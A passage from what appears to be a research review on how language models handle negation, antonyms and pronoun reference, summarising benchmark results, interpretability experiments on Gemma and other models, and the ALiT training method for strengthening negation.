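The two commercial models did best on the plain questions, but an open model, Gemma 3-27B, had the highest change rate. Its small lead over Claude Sonnet 5 means little, because each model's rate covers only the questions it got right. Larger Gemma models changed their answers more often, whereas in Truong and colleagues' older tests, larger models made more errors. Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their averages cover only the four text sets.

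A changed answer can still be wrong. If a person has had two occupations, a model could name one for the plain question and the other for the negated question, and this would count as a change even though the second answer is wrong. The third measure also misses this error because it doesn't check whether the new answer is true. For questions with a single right answer, such as a country's capital, any other city correctly answers the negated question. The change rates therefore, if anything, slightly overstate how often the models answer negated questions correctly.

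GPT-5.6 Luna also scored the answers, including its own. Its scores matched the majority verdict of three researchers 96% of the time on a sample of Gemma 3-12B's answers, so the scoring seems sound, at least for Gemma's answers.

### Confident answers and favourite answers

Yoon and colleagues found that, on average for the six open models, the higher the probability a model gave its original answer, such as "Madrid", the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated. The strength of this pattern varied between models.

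Their explanation is that "not" corrects the model's answer by only a limited amount. If it shifts the logits by 5 points in favour of the best alternative, the model changes its answer when "Madrid" was ahead by 3 points but still answers "Madrid" when it was ahead by 8.

The models also tended to repeat certain answers to negated questions of a given type, which Yoon and colleagues call negation bias. Suppose a model usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital. That answer is correct for Spain but wrong for France. When a model's original answer was also its most common answer under negation, the change rate was lower in 42 of 44 combinations of model and test set. For Gemma 3-12B, it was 34.2%, compared with 53.2% for other questions.

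Part of this gap may come from how the researchers identified the favourites. They counted every answer a model gave to negated questions, including repeats, so an answer that the model often repeats is more likely to count as a favourite. However, their experiments on the models' internal workings suggest that the bias is real.

### From "Madrid" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. To find out how negation works when it succeeds, they used only cases in which the model had given a suitable alternative. Their account of Gemma 3-12B has five parts, and the last three happen together:

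1. In early layers, attention heads carry information about the "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, here "the capital of". In the middle layers, other heads carry it on to the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms. The direct route from "not" to the last token contributes very little.
2. At the last token, the "not" shifts the model's internal activity in a similar direction whatever the question is. The average similarity between a single shift and the mean shift was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This shared shift is the negation signal. It is too uniform to specify "Paris", so the model must choose the alternative later.
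3. Heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" by attending to "Spain" now attend to it less. In one head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%.
4. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
5. Some MLP neurons favour particular cities, such as "Paris". They tend to favour similar candidates even when the original answers differ, which fits the idea of negation bias.

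The researchers also separated the model's activity into a part that determines the kind of answer and a part that determines which answer of that kind the model gives. Negating a question left the first part largely unchanged but moved the second in a similar direction for all questions of the same kind, towards the answer the model gave most often when such questions were negated.

### Testing the account by intervening

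Yoon and colleagues tested whether these components cause the change by undoing their effects one at a time while Gemma 3-12B processed negated questions. If the account is right, the original answer should come back.

| Intervention | How often the original answer came back |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Subtract the negation signal | 41.8% |
| Reset five attention heads to their state without "not" | 37.4% |
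| Reset 256 neurons to their state without "not" | 43.6% |
| Reset both the heads and the neurons | 56.3% |

Resetting the same number of randomly chosen components hardly affected the balance between the two answers, so the selected components matter. But they don't explain everything, because nearly half of the answers stayed changed even when the researchers reset both sets.

The evidence for a shared signal is weaker in other models. Subtracting the signal brought back the original answer in 40.1% of cases in Gemma 3-4B, up from 13.8% without intervention. In Qwen3.5-9B the figure rose only from 1.1% to 11.6%, and in Llama 3.1-8B it didn't rise, although the layer used for Llama wasn't the most effective.

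The neurons seem to suppress "Madrid" at least as much as they promote "Paris". When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to the "not", both the original answer and the alternative became less probable. The original answer's probability fell much further, so the alternative became over 1,000 times as probable relative to it.

The researchers found the same changes, but weaker, in 606 cases where Gemma 3-12B repeated its answer. The head whose attention to words like "Spain" fell to 8.6% in successful cases had 17.2% of its attention on them in these failures. When the researchers removed what five such heads took from those words, the model still repeated its answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the neurons' response cut repetition to 58.6%, and doing both cut it to 57.6%.

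So a stronger correction can prevent many failures, but it is less clear why one is needed when the model is confident in the answer. One possible reason is that these heads retrieve "Madrid" more strongly in the failed cases. They should then also give it more support in those cases when the question is asked without "not". Yoon and colleagues did not find this in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3-4B the support was lower in failures. The link between a model's confidence in an answer and its repeating that answer is therefore still only a correlation.

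### Does this conflict with construction?

Zhou and colleagues concluded that models handle negation mainly by building a representation of something like "not an amphibian". This account has a lot in common with one based on suppressing "Madrid", although the two seem to conflict. Both include suppression as well as promotion, and in both, information about the negation reaches the end of the prompt through other words.

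The two accounts differ mainly in how the new answer depends on the excluded one. According to Zhou and colleagues, models promote words that suit the particular idea being negated, such as "solid" for "not gas". Yoon and colleagues found that the candidates models promote depend mostly on the type of question. The tasks could explain this difference, because "gas" appears in the prompt and has obvious alternatives, whereas "Madrid" doesn't appear in the prompt and any other city would be correct.

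The two accounts differ more on why models fail. Zhou and colleagues blame shortcut heads that override a working mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues blame the mechanism itself for being too weak or for favouring the wrong answer. These explanations partly overlap, since a correction is only too weak relative to whatever supports the original answer. Switching off late attention fixed many of the failures Zhou and colleagues studied, while removing part of the output of five heads fixed only about 5% of those Yoon and colleagues studied. But the first intervention was far broader, so the comparison doesn't show which account is right. Both groups studied Llama 3.1-8B, one before instruction tuning and the other after, so a good next step would be to run both sets of tests on both versions.

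### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is too weak, one remedy is to train the model to make it stronger. Yoon and colleagues call their method Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It starts from the model's own logits on the plain question, *p*, and on the negated question, *n*, and exaggerates the difference between them:

target logits = *p* + *β*(*n* − *p*), with *β* ≥ 1

When *β* is 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. A larger *β* extends the change in the same direction. The method uses the smallest *β* at which some other token leads the original answer by at least the margin the original answer had over its closest rival on the plain question. The invented logits below show how this works.

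| | "Madrid" | "Paris" | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 12 | 8 | "Madrid" by 4 |
| Negated question | 10 | 9 | "Madrid" by 1 |
| Target, *β* = 2.67 | 6.67 | 10.67 | "Paris" by 4 |

The "not" lowers "Madrid" by 2 points and raises "Paris" by 1, which isn't enough to put "Paris" ahead. Multiplying both changes by 2.67 puts "Paris" ahead by the required 4 points. The correction is stronger when the model is more confident in its answer to the plain question. If "Madrid" had led by only 1 point on that question, the same changes would have put "Paris" ahead by 2 and would not need to be multiplied.

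Training then minimises this loss:

*L* = KL(*q* ‖ *t*) + 4*L*₀

Here *t* is the probability distribution from the target logits, and *q* is the model's current distribution for the negated question. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ and is zero when they match. *L*₀ penalises changes to the model's answers on plain questions.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specified alternative, unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer an alternative to the original answer. Answer diversity is the share of answers that differ from the most common answer in their category.

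| Training method | Change rate, PopQA | Change rate, other five sets | Category preservation, other five sets | Answer diversity, other five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

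ALiT had the lowest change rate of the four methods. But after unlikelihood training or DPO, over 40% of the changed answers no longer belonged to the right category. Supervised fine-tuning kept answers in the right category but made the model rely on a few stock answers. On PopQA its diversity was 8.0%, so about 92% of the answers in a typical category were identical. This reliance also made negation bias worse. When the original answer was the model's favourite, supervised fine-tuning lowered the change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%.

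Those last figures are hard to reconcile with the table. For questions where the original answer was not the favourite, the change rate after ALiT was 67.1%, and no weighted average of 67.1% and 40.2% can reach 85%. The researchers may have grouped or weighted the questions differently. Either way, ALiT seems to have reduced the problem with favourite answers but not eliminated it.

The model's accuracy on plain questions held steady. But every negated question in the tests requires a different answer from the plain version, so the tests can't show whether the model now also changes its answer when "not" shouldn't affect it.

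### Learning negation from ordinary text

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, gave BERT and RoBERTa extra training on Wikipedia sentences, without needing any questions or answers. They used two tasks. In one, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next sentence contains a negation. In the other, it reads two sentences and judges whether the second is the real continuation or a version with a negation added or removed. For example, the real continuation of "The computer screen stayed blank" is "It didn't display any images", and the altered version is "It displayed some images".

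The models were tested on CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about passages that contain negation. It includes edited versions of each passage that paraphrase the negation, change its scope or remove it. The paraphrase shouldn't change the answer but the other edits may, so a model can't do well just by reacting to a cue.

The second task helped more consistently than the first. It raised the larger RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.9% to 68.0%, and the share of questions it got right for every version of the passage from 29.6% to 34.0%. For the smaller RoBERTa, that share rose from 2.4% to 17.6%. Even then, the larger model still failed on at least one version for about two thirds of the questions.

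Rezaei and Blanco also used Kassner and Schütze's negated statements. On one group of these, the larger RoBERTa's error rate fell from 14.3% to 0.4%. But Rezaei and Blanco warn that a model could reach 0% by answering at random whenever a statement contains a negation. Random answers could also produce a good answer change rate, so the category preservation rate is needed alongside it.

Combining the two training tasks lowered the larger RoBERTa's accuracy on the plain versions of the same group of statements from 15.5% to 3.7%. ALiT avoided a drop like this, perhaps because its loss function is explicitly designed to preserve the answers to plain questions. The two studies used different models and tests, so their gains can't be compared directly. Testing a model trained with ALiT on CondaQA would show whether it had learned when an answer should stay the same.

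### Are the questions too odd?

Hardly anyone needs to know what is not the capital of Spain, so a model could reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error and answer "Madrid", especially as "What is now the capital of Spain?" differs by only one letter. Yoon and colleagues didn't screen out odd questions, and they told GPT-5.6 Luna not to reject a question just because it was unusual. Treating "not" as a typing error could also explain the effect of confidence, since a model that is very confident in an answer might also be more confident that the person wanted it.

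Models seem to be influenced by what people usually mean. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models questions such as "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?" Logically, both have the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time with "incorrect" but only 17.5% with "not correct", and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. Hasan and colleagues note that the "not correct" version can sound like a request for agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 84.5% of those questions, as many people probably would in conversation.

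A model that completes the unfinished RippleEdits sentence "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ..." with "association football player" has written a false statement, whatever it took the person to mean. All eight models repeated their answers more often on these unfinished sentences than on PopQA's questions. The two sets cover different facts, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, but one would expect the opposite result if odd questions were the main problem.

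Models also have trouble with negation when they only have to check a statement. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) gave small open models statements to check against supplied information, then added a "not" that reversed the correct verdict. On one set of answers to questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3%, and guessing would give about 50%. Three of the models did worse on the negated versions in 17 of 18 comparisons.

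The oddness of the questions probably explains some of the repeated answers, but not most of them. It is hard to be more exact because Yoon and colleagues checked the questions and scored some of the models' answers, but didn't ask people to answer the questions. Their claim that people, unlike models, use the original answer to decide what to exclude also rests on earlier psychological research. It would help to test people, and to ask models to "name a city that is not the capital of Spain", which nobody would mistake for a typing error.

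### Does reasoning first help?

Yoon and colleagues don't state whether the two commercial models could reason before answering, or what instructions came with the questions. At least one of the open models lacked built-in reasoning, since *MemoReason* (2026) describes OLMo 3-7B-Instruct as the counterpart of a separate "Think" model. The internal analysis also examines the answer as it forms at the end of the prompt, before any written reasoning. The results are therefore best read as showing what models do when they answer immediately.

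A reasoning model could first write "The capital of Spain is Madrid, so I need another city", which would put the excluded answer into the text and make rejecting it a separate step. This might not help every model, since older models in Truong and colleagues' tests made more errors when the positive statement came first.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the negation of a formal logic formula from four options. For example, the negation of "every guest ate and the band played" is "some guest didn't eat or the band didn't play". Deeper formulas have more statements nested inside one another. The ranges below cover three ways of naming the variables.

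| Model | Reasoning model? | Accuracy at depth 4 | Accuracy at depth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | yes | 95–100% | 62–80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 95–100% | 55–57% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 85–95% | 68–82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not in this test | 95–100% | 62–82% |
| GPT-4o | no | 72–82% | 23–40% |

OpenAI's o1 did much better than GPT-4o, but Google's reasoning model did worse on the deepest formulas than its counterpart without reasoning. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, got only 15% of the shallowest formulas right, worse than guessing, but 68 to 82% of the deepest. Deeper formulas should be harder, so this suggests a problem with the test or the answer format. The samples were also small. Malek and colleagues attribute the errors on their logic tasks to guessing, miscopied formulas and mistakes that accumulate over many steps, so the results are better evidence about long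 calculations than about a single "not".

Another of their tests is closer to the Madrid problem. They took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. In one, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and then all of them are maroon.

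Reasoning models were less accurate on the easy versions than on the originals. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 59.8% for o1, from 93.8% to 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3. The models did better when the researchers moved the easy puzzles to an unfamiliar setting, so familiarity was at least part of the problem. As with "Madrid", the models often gave the answer to the familiar question even though a small change had reversed the right answer. Reasoning models did better than most of the others on the edited puzzles, so reasoning seems to reduce this kind of error without preventing it.

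Other results suggest that strong models can handle negation well when the rest of the task is manageable. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models scoring above 90% overall generally handled inferences with negation reliably, although GPT-4o fell to chance or below on some types. In *SciTrek* (2025), by contrast, no model gave exactly correct answers to more than 19% of 132 negated questions about long collections of scientific articles. Three models usually planned correctly in their reasoning but then got the intermediate counts wrong.

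*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on long chains of relations using "in front of" and "behind", each in two equivalent wordings. With medium or high reasoning effort, the model was nearly perfect up to a chain length of 1,024. At 2,048, even with high effort, it got 94.0% right in the original wording and 65.0% in the equivalent one. Although these chains don't test negation, they suggest that more reasoning extends the range of problems a model can handle but doesn't stop the wording from affecting its accuracy.

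Reasoning may also change how a model interprets an odd question. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models read "some" and "or" more literally, so that "some guests left" can be true even if all of them did. If the same holds for "not", a model that reasons first should be less likely to treat the word as a mistake and more likely to name a city other than Madrid.

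## Antonyms and their negations

An antonym can reverse a sentence's meaning without any "not". Antonyms are hard to learn from text because opposites appear in nearly the same sentences. Language models still learn them, and researchers have found parts of models that turn a word into its opposite. Models have more trouble when they must notice an opposite without being asked about it, or combine it with another reversal.

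### Why "hot" and "cold" look alike

Language models learn what a word means from the words around it. This works because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, which is called the distributional hypothesis. But opposites share contexts too. Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis*, point out that a sentence about a little boy cuddling a teddy bear works just as well if "boy" is replaced with "girl". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) gives the example of "happy" and "sad", which both go with "person", "feeling" and "day".

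The invented counts below show how often four adjectives appear near four other words.

| | water | weather | tea | advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| cold | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| scalding | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| legal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Each row is a vector, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

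For "hot" and "cold", the top of the fraction is 40 × 40 + 30 × 40 + 20 × 10 = 3,000. The bottom is √2,900 × √3,300, or about 3,094, so the similarity is 0.97. "Hot" has a similarity of 0.83 with "scalding" and 0.03 with "legal". By this measure, "hot" is closer to its opposite than to "scalding", which means "very hot".

Modern language models learn their vectors by predicting words instead of counting them, and they adjust each vector to the sentence. But what helps a model predict the words around "hot" mostly helps with "cold" as well, so the two words get highly similar vectors. The similarity is partly justified because both words describe temperature, but it doesn't show that they are at opposite ends of the scale.

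One remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts trained word vectors by pushing antonyms apart and pulling synonyms together. Someone has to supply the lists of antonyms and synonyms, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes.

The distributional explanation has limits. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), a baseline that gave each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence, did better on antonyms than three language models. The suggested reason is that antonymy depends on particular words as well as meanings. For example, "big" pairs with "little" and "large" with "small", though "big" and "large" mean much the same. Fixed vectors preserve more information about which word was used. So ordinary text contains information about opposites, even if the similarity between two vectors doesn't reveal it.

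### Early tests of antonyms

*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models could use "not" correctly with antonyms. Models had to complete sentences such as "He was ... fast, he was very slow" with either "not" or a word like "very". The right choice here is "not", but it would be "very" if "rapid" replaced "slow". Half of the 500 test sentences used antonyms and half used synonyms, so guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa-large scored 75%, but four other versions of BERT and RoBERTa scored 51 to 57%. Two of the researchers took the test and averaged 90%.

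They then trained only the final part of each model, which turns its vectors into an answer, on up to 4,000 examples. RoBERTa-large reached 91%, but a baseline built on fixed word vectors reached 80%, about the same as the BERT models. A system can therefore learn to separate opposites from labelled examples even when their vectors are close.

Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, ran the test on 29 models, and 22 scored within ten points of chance. Rewording the question to ask whether one sentence was a synonym of the other raised the smallest GPT-2 model's score from 53.3% to 59.6% but lowered the largest's from 60.6% to 48.4%.

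Jang and colleagues asked models to complete sentences such as "happy is the synonym of ..." and "happy is the antonym of ...". A model could answer with any word, so the task has no simple chance level. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it appeared on a list of words with the opposite relation, such as synonyms when the model was asked for an antonym. The models' top answer was wrong in this sense for 41.9% of antonym prompts and 1.4% of synonym prompts.

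That contrast exaggerates the difference between the two tasks. The models often repeated the word in the question, about 37% of the time for both kinds of question when the published rates for the six models are averaged. Repeating "happy" is wrong as an antonym, but it isn't on the list of wrong answers for a synonym. Copying therefore probably explains most of the 41.9%.

In their other test, which gives a clearer result, a model has to classify two words as synonyms or antonyms. There are equal numbers of each, so chance is 50%. Jang and colleagues trained some classifiers on the output of an unchanged model and trained others together with the whole model. Truong and colleagues later gave larger models the same task in a prompt.

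| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Classifier on the unchanged model | 53.5% |
| ELECTRA-large | Classifier on the unchanged model | 72.7% |
| BERT-large | Whole model retrained | 92.5% |
| ELECTRA-large | Whole model retrained | 95.4% |
| GPT-3 | Prompt | 50.1% |
| InstructGPT | Prompt | 68.7% |
| InstructGPT | Prompt with definitions | 78.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Prompt with definitions | 50.7% |

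The definitions in the last two rows explained that antonyms have opposite meanings and synonyms similar ones. Adding them raised InstructGPT's accuracy by more than nine points, so a short explanation can help a model that already knows something about the words. But even with the definitions, Flan-T5-XXL did no better than guessing. Luz de Araujo and Roth gave this model, among others, the rule that "more X" and "less antonym(X)" mean the same. If it couldn't tell antonyms from synonyms, it could hardly have applied that rule, although the format of the question may also have contributed to its poor result.

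Jang and colleagues also tried a remedy that supplements what models learn from context. They trained models to judge whether a definition fitted a word, using about 150,000 dictionary-style definitions. With RoBERTa-large otherwise unchanged, the accuracy of a classifier built on it then rose by 17.1 points, from 69.1% to about 86%. Smaller models gained less, and one got slightly worse.

These are old models. Truong and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which ChatGPT understood antonyms and negation much better than its predecessors.

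### From "not happy" to "sad"

People often take "not happy" to mean "sad", but are less likely to take "not sad" to mean "happy". Hénot-Mortier (2024), in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, tested whether language models share this asymmetry.

One explanation from linguistics is that negative adjectives contain a hidden "not". On this view, "sad" is roughly "not happy", so a speaker who says "not happy" may well mean "sad". But "not sad" is then roughly "not not happy", a roundabout way of saying "happy", so a listener assumes that a speaker who chose it meant something else, perhaps "all right". This inference should be stronger when the "not" is visible, like the "un-" in "unlucky".

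Hénot-Mortier used 107 pairs of adjectives, 48 of them with a visible negative prefix, in sentences like these:

- He is not tall. She too is short.
- He is not short. She too is tall.

The "too" makes sense only if "not tall" means "short" in the first example and "not short" means "tall" in the second. A model with the human asymmetry should therefore give the second example a higher surprisal. A word's surprisal is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word, and a sentence's surprisal is the sum over its words.

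GPT-2, BERT and XLNet assigned higher surprisal on average to the second kind of sentence, which people would also find more surprising, but RoBERTa did not. A separate test measured directly whether two models treat "He is not tall" as implying "He is short". DeBERTa showed the same asymmetry as people, while a version of RoBERTa showed the reverse.

The successful models seem to have succeeded for the wrong reasons. If GPT-2 had drawn the inference, its surprisal should have risen at the final adjective, when "tall" follows "not short". Instead it rose at the first adjective, because GPT-2 assigned "not short" a lower probability than "not tall". Positive adjectives are more common in English, and GPT-2's surprisal closely tracked adjective frequency. With BERT, a difference appeared at "She", which is the same in both examples.

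In BERT's and GPT-2's vectors, "not tall" was slightly closer to "short" than "not short" was to "tall", which fits the human pattern. But when Hénot-Mortier plotted the vectors in two dimensions, the plain adjectives formed one cluster and the negated ones another. Adding "not" had moved "tall" more towards other negated words than towards "short".

The 2020 suite's test of negated antonyms treats "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative" as the same. Everyday usage seemed to support that label, but people infer "positive" from "not negative" less readily than they infer "negative" from "not positive". The label would be easier to defend if the questions compared "a negative person" with "a person who is not positive".

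### Telling a negation from other conflicts

A statement can conflict with another without being its negation. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tested whether models know the difference. Each of the 1,261 test questions gives a sentence and four options, and the model has to pick the negation. For "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", the options could be as follows (the last two are invented).

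| Option | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Negation (right) | He did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting. |
| Local negation | He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting. |
| Contradiction | He kept the report to himself and stayed at home. |
| Paraphrase | He handed in the report and went to the meeting. |

The local negation and the contradiction both conflict with the original, but all three would be false if he had attended the meeting without submitting the report. Only the negation is true whenever the original is false. Similarly, So and colleagues count replacing "alive" with "dead" as a negation, but replacing "happy" with "unhappy" as a contradiction, because a person may be neither happy nor unhappy.

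Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose correctly in 46 to 54% of cases without examples, depending on the instructions and how it gave its answer, compared with 25% for guessing. It chose the local negation in 33 to 40% of cases and the contradiction in only 7 to 13%, so it had more trouble with the scope of a "not" than with opposites and other conflicts. It did worst on sentences with two joined clauses, like the one above, where it chose the local negation about half the time.

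Training on 3,772 sentences with their negations raised the model's accuracy to between 64 and 79%. Larger models generally did better. People did well on average, though some found the distinctions difficult. So and colleagues wrote the negated options by hand because language models struggled to write them, often negating only part of the sentence.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

A writer can express the same negation with a prefix, as in "incorrect", or with a separate "not". The test of probability words by Hasan and colleagues compared the two. In one item, the premise is that Savir must be at a party, and the question is "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The correct answer is "no" whether the question uses "incorrect" or "not correct".

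Across 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Of these models, 25 were more accurate with the prefixed words. Gemma 4-12B had the largest gap, scoring 77.6% with the prefixed words and 13.7% with "not".

Results for other wordings show that the word "not" isn't always to blame:

| Start of the question | Accuracy, all models |
|---|---|
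| Is it false that ...? | 58.4% |
| Is it not probable that ...? | 56.5% |
| Is it incorrect that ...? | 56.0% |
| Is it invalid to conclude that ...? | 48.8% |
| Does it not follow that ...? | 29.2% |

"Is it not probable that ...?" can also be read as a request for agreement, but models handled it about as well as "incorrect". So that reading can't fully explain the difficulty with "Is it not correct that ...?". Hasan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from putting "not" into the phrase that asks whether a conclusion follows.

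Some of the low scores also come from models that favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance on both the questions whose answer was "yes" and those whose answer was "no". The researchers turned reasoning off or down where they could, so the results mostly show how models answer immediately.

In this test, models often found an antonym easier than a "not". "False" and "incorrect" each express the reversal in one familiar word, whereas with "not correct" the model has to combine two. This is a little surprising for "incorrect", because models often fail to separate a prefix cleanly from the rest of its word. Hénot-Mortier found that GPT-2 and RoBERTa separated prefixes like "un-" from the adjective in only 21% of cases. Perhaps a model learns "incorrect" as a whole word and doesn't need to recognise the "in-".

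### How models produce an opposite

Models can also give an antonym when asked. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced its features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. In each language, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active. Together they activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

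*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* supports this account with an experiment. When the researchers replaced the model's activity for "antonym" with its activity for "synonym", the model completed "The opposite of small is" with "little". The model therefore represents the relation separately from the word it applies to.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the experiment with individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some neurons, mostly in the early and middle layers, responded to the word's meaning in any language. Others responded to the language and were most numerous in the final layers.

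Earlier work had traced the antonym relation to a small number of attention heads. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of word pairs with a shared relation, such as words and their antonyms, followed by a new word whose partner the model had to supply. They used activation patching to find the heads that mattered. While the model read lists with shuffled answers, which hid the task, they replaced one head's output with its average output on the correct lists and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

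The researchers selected the ten attention heads in GPT-J with the largest effect across many tasks. They added together these heads' average outputs on the antonym lists to get a single "function vector" for antonyms. When they added this vector to the model's activity, the model produced antonyms even without any example pairs. It often did so even when the prompt called for a synonym. After "The word *x* can be understood as a synonym for", the vector raised the share of antonym answers from 2.4% to 52.7%.

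These figures cover only words for which GPT-J already gave the right antonym after ten examples. Still, *Causal Head Gating* (2025) used a different method on antonyms and five other tasks and found that the heads identified in this way helped the models perform them.

The function vector triggers a computation in later layers. It can't be a fixed offset from each word's vector to its antonym's. If adding a vector *v* to "hot" gave "cold", then adding *v* to "cold" would have to give "hot", since each is the antonym of the other. Then 2*v* = 0, so *v* would be zero and "hot" and "cold" would have the same vector.

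### Why "less pessimistic" is harder

A model that can name the opposite of "pessimistic" may still fail to recognize that "How can I become more optimistic?" and "How can I become less pessimistic?" mean the same thing. RoBERTa classified every pair like this as different. A prompt for the opposite of "pessimistic" specifies the relation and requires only one word. The paired questions don't mention opposites, so the model has to identify "optimistic" and "pessimistic" as antonyms, combine that with the change from "more" to "less", and classify the pair as "same" or "different".

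If "more" and "optimistic" count as +1, and "less" and "pessimistic" as −1, multiplying a phrase's two signs gives its direction.

| Phrase | Product | Words changed from "more optimistic" | Compared with "more optimistic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| less optimistic | −1 | 1 | different |
| more pessimistic | −1 | 1 | different |
| less pessimistic | +1 | 2 | same |

A model that treats each changed word as further evidence of a difference will get the first two right. It will get "less pessimistic" wrong, and with more confidence than on the others. RoBERTa's results fit this pattern. The opposite shortcut fails too. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's experiment, the retrained model began to call "more X" and "more antonym of X" the same. ChatGPT made a related error with "worry" and "not worry" by counting one "not" as two reversals.

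Producing an antonym and recognising one may also depend on different parts of a model. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the attention heads that cause a model to carry out a task with those that represent the underlying concept the same way across formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The top 20 heads of each kind had almost no overlap. A model could therefore reliably complete "The opposite of small is" using a mechanism that contributes little when it compares two questions.

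The evidence for the two sides of this gap comes mostly from different models. RoBERTa misjudged "less pessimistic", while the work on internal mechanisms used GPT-J, Llama and Claude. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has neurons for finding antonyms but chose the wrong option in about half of the Thunder-NUBench questions, mainly because of scope. A more informative test would be to ask one model both for the opposite of "pessimistic" and whether the two questions mean the same, with and without reasoning.

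## Pronouns and the people they refer to

Swapping the two pronouns in the question "If Antonio and Tara were alone, do you think he would reject her?" reverses its meaning, even though the question contains no negation or antonym. A reader has to link "he" to Antonio and "her" to Tara, which depends on knowing which names usually belong to men and which to women. The reader then has to keep track of who would reject whom.

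Language models are now good at working out who a pronoun refers to when a short text gives clear evidence. The open models that researchers have tested do worse when the text also discusses a second person with a different pronoun. Language models seldom point out that a pronoun is unclear unless the prompt mentions that it might be.

### What the "he" and "she" test measures

The 2020 suite pairs the question about Antonio and Tara with one that ends "do you think she would reject him?" The right answer is always "different", whoever "he" and "she" are, so a model could pass just by noticing that the words differ. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle co-reference.

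A failure on this test is also hard to interpret. RoBERTa failed 96.6% of these pairs, but it may have failed before it got to linking pronouns to names. Similarly, the 37-point loss under written rules shows that models more often treated the two questions as the same, but they may not have confused Antonio with Tara.

A better test would compare "he would reject her" with these two endings:

| Ending of the second question | Right answer |
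|---|---|
| ... do you think Antonio would reject Tara? | same |
| ... do you think Tara would reject Antonio? | different |

Both endings contain the same words, so a model can't tell them apart by counting changes and has to link "he" to Antonio. Half of the questions should begin "If Tara and Antonio were alone", so that a model can't infer the answer from the order of the names.

### Winograd schemas and the argument over common sense

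The best-known tests of pronouns use pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Terry Winograd gave this example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader seems to need common sense about who fears violence and who might advocate it. A program that always chose the councilmen would get one of the two right.

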